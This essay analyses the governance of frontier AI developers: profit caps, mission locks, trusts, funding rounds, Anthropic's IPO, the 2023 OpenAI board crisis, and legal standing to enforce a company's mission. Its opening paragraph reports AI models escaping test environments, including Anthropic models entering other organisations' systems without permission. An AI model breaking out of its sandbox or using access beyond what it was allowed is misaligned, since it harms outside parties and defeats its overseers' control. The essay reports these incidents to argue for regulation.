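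Recent incidents support the case for rules that cover all developers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The three companies have very different ownership structures, none of which prevented these incidents. The disclosures can't show which company has the most accidents, though, since a more careful company may find and report more of them.

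### Slow laws and well-informed companies

Defenders of ownership design reply that the law may come too late. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Fan and Nguyen found that no agency had put the reporting rules into effect before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commission received its enforcement powers two years after the AI Act came into force. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt their structures without waiting for a legislature. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help during the transition, so he and these defenders disagree mainly about how long to rely on it.

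Hart and Zingales also have doubts about relying on governments to deal with harm, although the scholars who borrow their theory favour regulation. The two distrust the political process and note that some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to put into a rule. "Do not release a model until you understand it" is similarly hard to define. They would prefer to let shareholders vote on company policy, which removes the bidder's advantage because voters feel responsible for the result. But such votes would do little at SpaceX, where Musk has most of the votes, or at Anthropic, where the founders do.

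A company also knows its models better than any regulator, and can often see a danger before anyone outside has access. Outside auditors reduce this gap only if the company shows them what they need to see, including unreleased models it uses internally. A director with a legal right to the information and no fear of dismissal could help by telling the auditors where to look. The law can require a committee, but the owners decide whether its members will ask awkward questions, so ownership and regulation complement each other here.

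Competition is the best reason not to rely on ownership alone. Hart and Zingales show that fierce competition can reduce the profit a company gives up by behaving well. Suppose a company can make a billion units at $4 each by a dirty method or $6 each by a clean one. At a price of $10, staying clean costs it $2 billion of profit. If competition pushes the price down to $5, the clean company would close and give up only the $1 billion it could have earned by being dirty. But if there are only two companies, the clean one loses the market to a dirty rival, and the harm happens anyway. Frontier AI, with its handful of developers, looks more like the second case. A law that binds both companies prevents this, but only within the countries that enforce it, so Strine wants the richer democracies to act together.

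Owners can also weaken the law. Strine argues that technology companies use their money to persuade officials to accept whatever rules suit them, and he would require a supermajority of shareholders to approve any plan for political spending. Under a two-thirds rule, Zuckerberg could not approve a plan alone with his 60 per cent of Meta's votes, but Musk could with his 82 per cent at SpaceX.

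## What caps and mission locks cost in capital for compute

A developer that can't pay for compute soon falls behind its rivals, so a return cap or mission lock does little good if investors refuse to fund the company that adopts it. Investors give up profits under a cap and influence under a lock. Investors in a young company usually lose much more from the cap.

### What a cap takes from an investor

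Imagine that a venture capital firm puts $1 million into a young AI company. The stake has a 1 per cent chance of returning 1,000 times the money, a 9 per cent chance of returning 20 times, and a 90 per cent chance of returning nothing. Its average return is each outcome multiplied by its probability:

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.09 × 20 = 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 times the investment

| Cap | Contribution of the 1,000-times outcome | Contribution of the 20-times outcome | Average return |
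|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 times |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 times |
| 20 times | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 times |

A cap of 100 would affect this investor only once in a hundred tries, but it would remove about three-quarters of the stake's average value because it limits the rare, enormous successes that venture capital firms depend on.

The company could try to compensate the firm by selling its shares at a lower price. If the firm wanted an average return of three times its money, an uncapped company could raise $1 million by selling the firm about a quarter of the original stake. Under a cap of 100 times, the company would have to sell a stake about 11 per cent larger than the original, which is more than four times as much. Under a cap of 20 times, no stake would be large enough, because a 10 per cent chance of any return, capped at 20 times the investment, gives an average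 return of at most twice the investment.

If a charity is entitled to all returns above the cap, as OpenAI's nonprofit was, its expected gain equals the investors' expected loss. A cap that barely lowers investors' expected returns therefore provides almost nothing for the public.

High caps cost investors almost nothing once a company is very large. Someone who invests when the company is worth $1 trillion would make 100 times their money only if it became worth $100 trillion, which is most of the world's annual output. This investor might hope for something like a 10 per cent chance of five times the money, a 50 per cent chance of twice the money and a 40 per cent chance of losing half of it. The average return is then 1.7 times the investment, with or without a cap of 100 or even 20 times. A cap of three times would reduce the average to 1.5, and a cap of one and a half times would reduce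 it to 1.1.

OpenAI's later caps were single-digit multiples of the amount invested, low enough that they could limit investors' returns. They also made stakes harder to resell. If an early investor's stake had a ceiling of $100 million and was already worth $80 million, a buyer at that price could gain at most 25 per cent, while a buyer of ordinary shares in a rival could hope to double their money. Stakes bought in different years also had different ceilings, whereas a stock exchange listing requires identical shares that anyone can trade.

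### What a mission lock takes

A mission lock costs investors money only when the guardians make a decision that lowers the company's value and that investors would not have made. If investors see a 10 per cent chance that the guardians will hold back a product and so reduce the company's value by 30 per cent, the lock lowers the company's expected value by 3 per cent. It would have to lower expected value by three-quarters to cost investors as much as the cap of 100 in the example above.

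Most investors also give up little power they would have used. A pension fund that owns half a per cent of an ordinary company can't choose its directors either. The loss is greater for an investor like Microsoft, which might have demanded board seats in return for its billions. Investors may also fear that the guardians will do something unexpected, a risk that is hard to quantify. They can respond by asking for a lower price or declining to invest.

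### How OpenAI's cap ended

In 2019 OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. By late 2024 Microsoft alone had committed more than that. In October 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion, but Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a structure without profit caps. That debt would have equaled about half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

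On December 27, OpenAI (2024) wrote that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. It said investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. Fortune (2024) suggested that some investors might already have declined to invest because of the company's structure and profit cap.

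These reasons didn't distinguish between two changes. OpenAI wanted to replace capped stakes with ordinary shares and also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Investors' complaints about an unusual structure could have referred to either.

The largest investor, the Japanese technology investment group SoftBank, soon set its own condition, which was that OpenAI become a for-profit company. SoftBank had put $2.2 billion into OpenAI since September 2024, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*. On March 31, 2025, it agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*, $10 billion would arrive in April and $30 billion in December, if OpenAI had converted by the end of the year. SoftBank planned to pay $30 billion of the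 total itself and pass the other $10 billion to other investors. The Decoder (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the funding could drop to $20 billion if the conversion failed.

The condition put at least $10 billion at risk, but SoftBank did not threaten to withdraw completely. It was apparently willing to own a large capped stake if necessary. It may also have thought the conversion so likely that the fallback hardly mattered. A deadline is also a good way to pressure a company, whether or not its investors would leave.

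The attorneys general then insisted that the nonprofit keep control, but allowed OpenAI to give investors uncapped shares. Shortly before the deal closed, OpenAI still said it would let the company "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission". The caps ended on October 28, 2025, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank then owned about 11 per cent of OpenAI, and the nonprofit still appointed the company's directors.

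The best evidence that investors minded the cap more than the mission lock is that the same investor paid in full after OpenAI removed the cap but kept the lock. A small change in control weakens this evidence, because OpenAI's new board also had to weigh shareholders' interests in decisions outside safety and security.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI needed to remove its caps. Under them, it raised about $13 billion from Microsoft without any promise to convert, and later investors paid in another $10 billion or more while they waited for the conversion. Afterwards it raised far more, but so did Anthropic, which never had a cap. Between March 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI's valuation grew about 2.4-fold, from $300 billion to $730 billion, not counting the new money. Anthropic's grew more than sixfold, from $61.5 billion to $380 billion. Demand for AI shares would probably have raised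 OpenAI's valuation even with the cap.

### What investors have paid under mission control

OpenAI's March 2026 round attracted $122 billion in commitments, against an original target of $110 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* lists $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, and about $3 billion from individuals who invested through their banks. OpenAI needed the money because it had just added $111 billion to its forecast of how much cash it would use up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026).

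Amazon paid $15 billion at the start. The other $35 billion, more than a quarter of the round, reportedly depends on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Like SoftBank's condition, this one concerns how an investor gets its money out. Neither company is known to have demanded that the charity give up its power over the board.

Amazon and Nvidia had other reasons to invest, because they sell OpenAI computing power and chips. Alongside its investment, Amazon extended a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI by $100 billion over eight years, twice the amount it agreed to invest. An investor expecting that much business from a company may accept governance it would otherwise dislike. The two suppliers promised about two-thirds of the $122 billion, so the total is more than purely financial investors would pay for shares in a charity-controlled company.

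Anthropic's round in May 2026 is better evidence on this point. It raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*). Investment firms such as Altimeter Capital and Sequoia Capital led the round, and cloud companies supplied only $15 billion, which they had already promised (Quartz, 2026). Investors put in the other $50 billion when the trust could already elect most of Anthropic's directors.

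OpenAI found it harder to raise money that autumn. It first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company cut its target by $10 billion after some investors reduced their commitments. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Governance is unlikely to explain the change, because the Foundation had the same powers in March, when investors had offered more than OpenAI asked for. AI shares were falling, and OpenAI was losing money.

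### What Anthropic's listing raised

Reports of the proceeds from Anthropic's IPO differ because they count different shares. Most news stories used the size of the sale on November 18, when Anthropic set the price. Anthropic also gave the banks managing the sale 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Banks often receive such an option. They sell the extra shares to investors at the start, then buy them from the company or, if the price has fallen, on the market, which helps support the price. Anthropic's banks used the whole option, and the company published the final figures on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

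| Part of the sale, at $83 a share | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by Anthropic on the first count | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion |
| Sold by the co-founders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |
| **Total in most news reports** | **980 million** | **$81.3 billion** |
| Extra shares bought by the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| **Final total for the IPO** | **1,127 million** | **$93.5 billion** |
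| Private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion |
| **Everything** | **1,440.3 million** | **$119.5 billion** |

The $107.3 billion figure in some headlines is the first total plus the private placement (a sale to selected buyers outside the public offering). Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, and the founders received the rest.

Investors placed orders for nearly seven times the shares available in Anthropic's IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Anthropic raised the price from a planned $70 to $78 a share to $83 and sold 19 per cent more shares than planned, in a week when the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies had fallen 4.4 per cent.

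Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Anthropic had roughly $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which about $70.7 billion was due within 12 months of September 30. Anthropic now has around $250 billion, by a Financial Times estimate, enough for three and a half years at that rate but only a little more than a quarter of the total. Revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter, will help, but if growth slows, Anthropic will have to go back to investors, who may be less willing to invest next time.

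Anthropic can also borrow, and a lender's return is capped because the company owes only the loan and the interest, however much it earns. Lenders accept this because the company must pay them before its shareholders. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt, which it would repay after its other loans, yields about 8.5 per cent a year. A developer with steady revenue can therefore raise some capped money, but borrowing $100 billion at that rate would cost $8.5 billion a year. Six months of that interest would be $4.25 billion, more than the $3.9 billion of cash that Anthropic's operations generated in the first half of 2026.

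### Looking for a governance discount

If investors disliked Anthropic's mission lock, they should have paid less for its shares than they would have without the lock. Nobody can observe the price without the lock, but several other prices provide indirect evidence.

In the private placement, seven technology companies bought non-voting Class N shares for the same $83 that the public paid for voting Class A shares. The buyers evidently thought the vote was worth little or nothing, which makes sense because the founders' 50.1 per cent can win any general vote anyway. The price is weaker evidence of how much investors would pay for votes that could change the board. The buyers also had unusual motives. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that Google and AMD were partly fulfilling earlier commitments, and several of the buyers sell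 chips or cloud services that Anthropic needs.

Estimates of the valuation moved with the market. The valuation of about $1.5 trillion was well below the $2 trillion that people had floated months earlier, but above the $1.1 trillion that some on Wall Street had suggested during the sell-off, when the governance rules were the same.

Anthropic's shares closed on their first day at $97, up 17 per cent. The company could have charged more, but the rise is close to the long-run American average for new listings, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic had to offer an unusual bargain. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* reports that the shares fell below $83 within days, and relays the Financial Times's view that a weak price may not change the managers' priorities much after they have raised so much money. Such insulation from the share price is an advantage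 of the mission lock for anyone worried about safety, but it also gives future investors a reason to want a discount.

Analysts and Anthropic both treated governance as a financial risk. Before the listing, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 but thought the prospectus could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range of any item on its scorecard. Much of that uncertainty concerned whether the founders would get extra votes and whether the trust would survive. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even when this hurt shareholders in the near term. A sensible buyer would pay somewhat less because of that warning, though probably not much less if the founders are right that safety helps sales.

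A small discount would also be impossible to detect among the much larger differences in how investors value these companies. Anthropic's May valuation was about 20 times its annualised revenue and OpenAI's March valuation was about 35 times, although both companies had mission locks. A 3 per cent discount would lower Anthropic's multiple from 20 to a little over 19, which is far smaller than the gap between the two companies. That gap reflects growth, costs and investors' mood.

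Research on ordinary companies suggests that investors care when insiders have far more votes than money at stake. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American companies with dual-class shares between 1995 and 2002. These companies' market value tended to be lower where insiders' voting power was further above their share of the profits, although the evidence was weaker in tests meant to rule out other explanations. Anthropic's founders also have more voting power than their share of the profits, and its trustees have votes with no share of the profits at all. But investors have good reason to fear insiders who use their votes to enrich themselves, and trustees without shares have less opportunity to do so.

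### SpaceX and the missing comparison

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 with no trust or foundation. Elon Musk kept more than four-fifths of the votes, and the company raised roughly $75 billion. Anthropic, which has a trust, raised about 8 per cent more in its IPO, not counting the extra shares its banks later bought. Investors were willing to put record sums into a frontier developer with a trust as well as one controlled by its founder.

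SpaceX is a poor match for Anthropic in other ways, though, because it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. Neither company's listing gave new shareholders any real control. The useful comparison would be with a listed frontier developer whose shareholders could replace the board, but none exists, because founders control Alphabet and Meta too.

| Sale | Amount | Who picks most of the board |
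|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion in commitments | A charitable foundation |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | A trust with no financial stake |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | About $75 billion | The founder |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $11 billion | A charitable foundation |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion privately | A trust with no financial stake |

Demand for AI shares was high in all of these sales except OpenAI's in November. When buyers want seven times as many shares as a company is selling, the company can impose terms that many dislike and still find enough buyers. A lock might be much more expensive for a developer that had fallen behind or was running out of cash, because it might raise no money at all unless it gave up the lock.

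Companies that never raised enough money also leave no valuation to study. If fifty investors turned down a founder whose company had a return cap or a powerful trust, that company would not appear among the frontier developers. Since OpenAI removed the only cap before the largest share sales, nobody knows whether it could have raised $122 billion with the cap in place, even at a much lower price.

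### Capped and mission-bound companies outside AI

The United Kingdom has a longer history with capped returns. In 2005 it introduced the community interest company (CIC) for businesses that exist to benefit a community, such as local bus services, nurseries and arts centres. An asset lock stops a CIC from handing its property to its owners. If the company closes, its shareholders get back at most what they paid for their shares, and anything left goes to a charity or another body with an asset lock.

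At first, a CIC could pay private shareholders a yearly dividend of no more than the Bank of England's base rate plus five percentage points on the price they had paid for their shares, and its total dividends could not exceed 35 per cent of distributable profits. When the Bank cut its rate to 0.5 per cent in 2009, the maximum dividend on £1,000 of new shares fell to £55 a year, which is very little for the risk of owning part of a small company.

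In response to complaints that the limits discouraged investors, regulators in 2010 raised the limit on each share to 20 per cent, or £200 a year on the same £1,000. In 2014 they removed it and kept the 35 per cent limit on the total. They also raised the limit on loan interest tied to the company's performance from 10 per cent to 20 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the looser rules brought in much more money. Most CICs have no shares to sell, so growth in the number of CICs is weak evidence of how investors responded. The government also introduced a tax break for investment in social enterprises in 2014, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the looser rules.

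The direction of the change is still informative because OpenAI moved the same way. The CIC rules and OpenAI both began with a ceiling on what each investor could earn, loosened it, and ended with a fixed division of the profits. A CIC can distribute at most 35 per cent of its distributable profits to private shareholders, and OpenAI gave its charity 26 per cent of the shares. Investors hoping for a rare success find a division much easier to accept than a cap. In the earlier example, giving 26 per cent of the stake's proceeds to a charity would leave the investor with an average return of 8.7 times, compared with 2.8 times under a cap of 100. The charity would receive 3.1 times the investment instead of 9, but it would also receive money from ordinary successes.

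Public benefit corporations (PBCs) commit to a mission but do not have to cap returns, so they offer evidence about how a mission commitment alone affects fundraising. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) examined nearly 300 American PBCs that raised more than $2.5 billion in private investment between 2013 and 2019. Their investors included ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms, so the legal form did not limit them to philanthropic money. But most of the investments were early and small, and the average company raised a little over $8 million.

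The study can't show whether PBCs got a worse price than similar companies without the label, or how many failed to raise money because of it. It also tests a very weak commitment. Investors in a PBC can usually still elect the directors and drop PBC status, so they have little reason to demand a discount. Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI don't have that power.

Some investors knowingly accept lower returns for a social purpose. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Barber, Morse and Yasuda compared ordinary venture capital funds with impact funds, which also aim to do social or environmental good. They estimated that investors in impact funds accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year lower. Over ten years, a fund that earned 12 per cent a year instead of 15 would leave its investors with about 23 per cent less money. That loss is far smaller than the three-quarters lost under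 a cap of 100 in the example. Investors willing to accept it include development banks, foundations and some public pension funds, but they would struggle to supply the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owed within a single year.

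## Whether mission control holds when it is challenged

Investors have put record sums into companies whose boards they can't choose, and some may have accepted those terms because they doubt that mission guardians would hold out in a serious dispute. The best evidence for that doubt is from November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive and reinstated him within five days.

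### Five days in November

In 2023 OpenAI still had its profit caps, and its nonprofit still ran the business directly. The nonprofit's board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive or remove another director. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

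On Friday, November 17, Altman learned on a video call that Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this made it harder for directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

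On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. The dispute also threatened employees' planned sale of some of their shares.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft and that their colleagues could join them.

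By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs, and that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The directors were probably right legally, since a charity must serve its purpose and owes nothing to its subsidiary's shareholders, but it was a disastrous message to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

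Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. The nonprofit kept all its legal powers, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who had used them to remove him, left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors were Bret Taylor, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened, and neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back at that point. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

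### What the former directors said under oath

Toner and McCauley gave video testimony in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said that the process began when Sutskever confided his worries about Altman to her. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the directors acted on what she called "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, not on one event. For example, she testified that the nonprofit's directors learned from social media that the company had launched ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal.

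McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure when she joined the board in 2018, because its designers meant it to resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and by 2023 the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described repeated crises, which she traced to Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. After the board dismissed Altman, she said, directors heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

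Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later backed Altman's return to keep the company from falling apart. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a short summary of the trial evidence, describes Murati as privately supporting the board while she discussed a possible return with Altman.

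Altman denied the accusations and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). He said there had been misunderstandings and criticised how the directors removed him.

### Why the board gave way

In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley blamed the structure, concluding that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. The board could decide who held which post, but it could not make researchers stay, and Microsoft owned the computing power. Nadella said that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so if the staff had moved there, it could have rebuilt much of the company without buying a share.

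Employees with shares stood to lose money, as the theory of superstakeholders would predict, but some who signed the letter were worried about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever's explanation was similar, and he told the court that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." He also had a financial stake, which he estimated at about $7 billion when he testified, according to ABC7 News.

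These motives strengthen the structural explanation. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in, because holding out would have sent the staff to a company where no one was charged with protecting that mission.

Other people blame the directors. They gave the public one vague sentence, surprised their most important partner and had no permanent successor ready. Shear reportedly threatened to quit unless the board showed him written evidence for its decision. Toner later said the directors had kept their plans secret because Altman would have worked to undermine them if he had found out. That explains why they gave no warning before Friday, but not why they stayed silent over the weekend. If employees had read Sutskever's memo, they might have been slower to sign the letter.

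On this view, other guardians could do better with the same powers by choosing a successor in advance, recording their reasons, and insisting that the company buy compute from several suppliers. This is reasonable advice, but Microsoft could have made the same offer to the staff of a much better-prepared board, and preparation would not have made the shares less valuable.

OpenAI's new board came closer to a third explanation, that the old board did not have good enough grounds to remove Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, and Altman rejoined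 the board.

The 2026 testimony weakens this explanation. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes, and three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman have now described under oath why they stopped believing him. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, told the jury that if this was true, the board should not have tolerated it even if the model turned out to be safe. However, nobody has established that it was true, and the witnesses who criticised Altman had taken part in removing him.

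If WilmerHale was right about the directors' reasons, they were trying to replace the person they relied on to tell them about dangerous models. The crisis therefore did not directly test whether directors can hold back a dangerous model that investors want to sell, which is the conflict mission guardians exist to handle. It is still a discouraging precedent, because staff and investors would have at least as much money at stake in a dispute over a release.

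The nonprofit's control did hold against an outsider. In early 2025, Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). A bidder for an ordinary company can bypass the directors by offering to buy stock directly from shareholders. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so its directors could refuse the offer, and they did. But OpenAI's managers also wanted to refuse, which made this a much easier decision than dismissing Altman.

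### DeepMind asks its owner for independence

DeepMind's leaders tried to get a mission lock after selling the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. They later decided they also needed legal independence and spent years negotiating for it, arguing that a single company should not control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build.

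Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of how DeepMind's talks with Alphabet, Google's parent, ended. DeepMind's leaders had suggested several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in spring 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

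Google had little reason to agree. It already owned everything DeepMind produced and paid for its research, and the founders had nothing to offer in exchange. They could have threatened to leave, but a new laboratory would have needed a backer as rich as Google. Founders have much more leverage before they sell, when a buyer may accept a mission lock to win the deal, as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's.

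Promises with no legal mechanism to enforce them have mostly lapsed. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. A group of London staff began a campaign for a union, which Google declined to recognise voluntarily.

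In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Pichai did not replace him as chief executive, but put DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in charge of daily operations, reporting to Pichai from California. Three engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing its independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Even if Google intends this, DeepMind has no legal right to that autonomy, and Google can withdraw it later.

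DeepMind's researchers also had scarce skills, and many disagreed with their employer, but they have not forced a reversal as OpenAI's staff did. They left one at a time for several companies, whereas OpenAI's employees agreed on a single demand and had an offer from one company to hire them all at once.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk started xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported at the time that xAI's stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law required it to publish an annual impact report.

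xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays CNBC's discovery of the change in state records. xAI had not filed the impact reports. A year after the change, Musk's own lawyer, Marc Toberoff, still described xAI as a public benefit corporation, so he apparently didn't know.

A month after dropping its public benefit status, xAI began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company and its supplier had promised pollution controls, but these were not in place when CNBC reported on the turbines, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act. MediaPost links the turbines to the change in status, but xAI might well have installed them anyway. Musk controlled the company, and Memphis residents could not have sued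 over its public benefit with or without the status. They could sue under environmental law, which applies to every kind of company.

The legal status gave nobody outside the company a say, so a founder could drop it without a public argument. If guardians had held their own rights, they would at least have had to agree or object.

### Who can go to court

A company's mission is much harder to ignore if somebody can sue to enforce it. In a Delaware PBC only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

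The difference between those two figures is enormous for a company as large as a frontier developer. Deutscher reported that OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2 per cent of which is $25 billion. While OpenAI remains private, only the Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and perhaps one or two other investors could sue alone, though employees could combine their shares to reach the threshold. Once OpenAI lists its shares, almost any investment fund could bring a case.

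A shareholder with enough stock to sue still faces several obstacles. The claim usually belongs to the company, so the shareholder must first ask the board to bring it or show that asking would be pointless. The balancing duty also leaves directors wide discretion. Delaware law lets the charter shield directors who have no conflict of interest from damages over the balance they struck, which leaves a court order as the realistic remedy. The first ruling on PBC directors' duties, in July 2026, favoured the directors, so no Delaware court has yet forced a PBC to put its public benefit ahead of profit.

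| Organisation | Who can sue over its mission |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| OpenAI Group PBC | While it is private, shareholders with 2%, about $25 billion of stock at the November 2026 valuation; California can also enforce its agreement |
| Anthropic, listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic itself, and groups of long-standing stockholders |
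| Google, Meta and SpaceX | Nobody, because they have no public benefit duty |

Shareholders can also remove the mission from the charter rather than violate it. The board must first approve an amendment to a Delaware charter, and then holders of a majority of the votes must agree. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of stock, that class votes separately. A PBC can become an ordinary company through the same steps, or merge into one.

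The board must approve an amendment before shareholders vote on it, so whoever chooses the directors can usually block it. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust therefore protect the mission better than the wording of either company's public benefit does. The Foundation must also consent to any change of mission, after notifying California. At a public benefit corporation with no such body, investors or a founder with most of the votes can elect directors who will propose the change.

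A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose but may decide not to. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* warned the attorneys general that the restructuring OpenAI proposed in December 2024 would take away their power to protect the public's interest in OpenAI's charitable purpose. The attorneys general kept much of that power by negotiating. California's attorney general declined Musk's request to join his case against OpenAI.

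### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a binding duty to use his donations for a charitable purpose. He also claimed that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped to break the trust. Musk's summary of the case was that Altman "stole a charity" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He wanted the court to remove Altman and make the defendants pay OpenAI's charitable arm. The Decoder (2026) put the claim at $134 billion.

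OpenAI answered that the donations came with no conditions and that it had needed to restructure to compete with Google. It portrayed Musk as a competitor who sued only after failing to gain control of OpenAI himself. Altman testified that Musk had repeatedly tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. He also recalled that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children.

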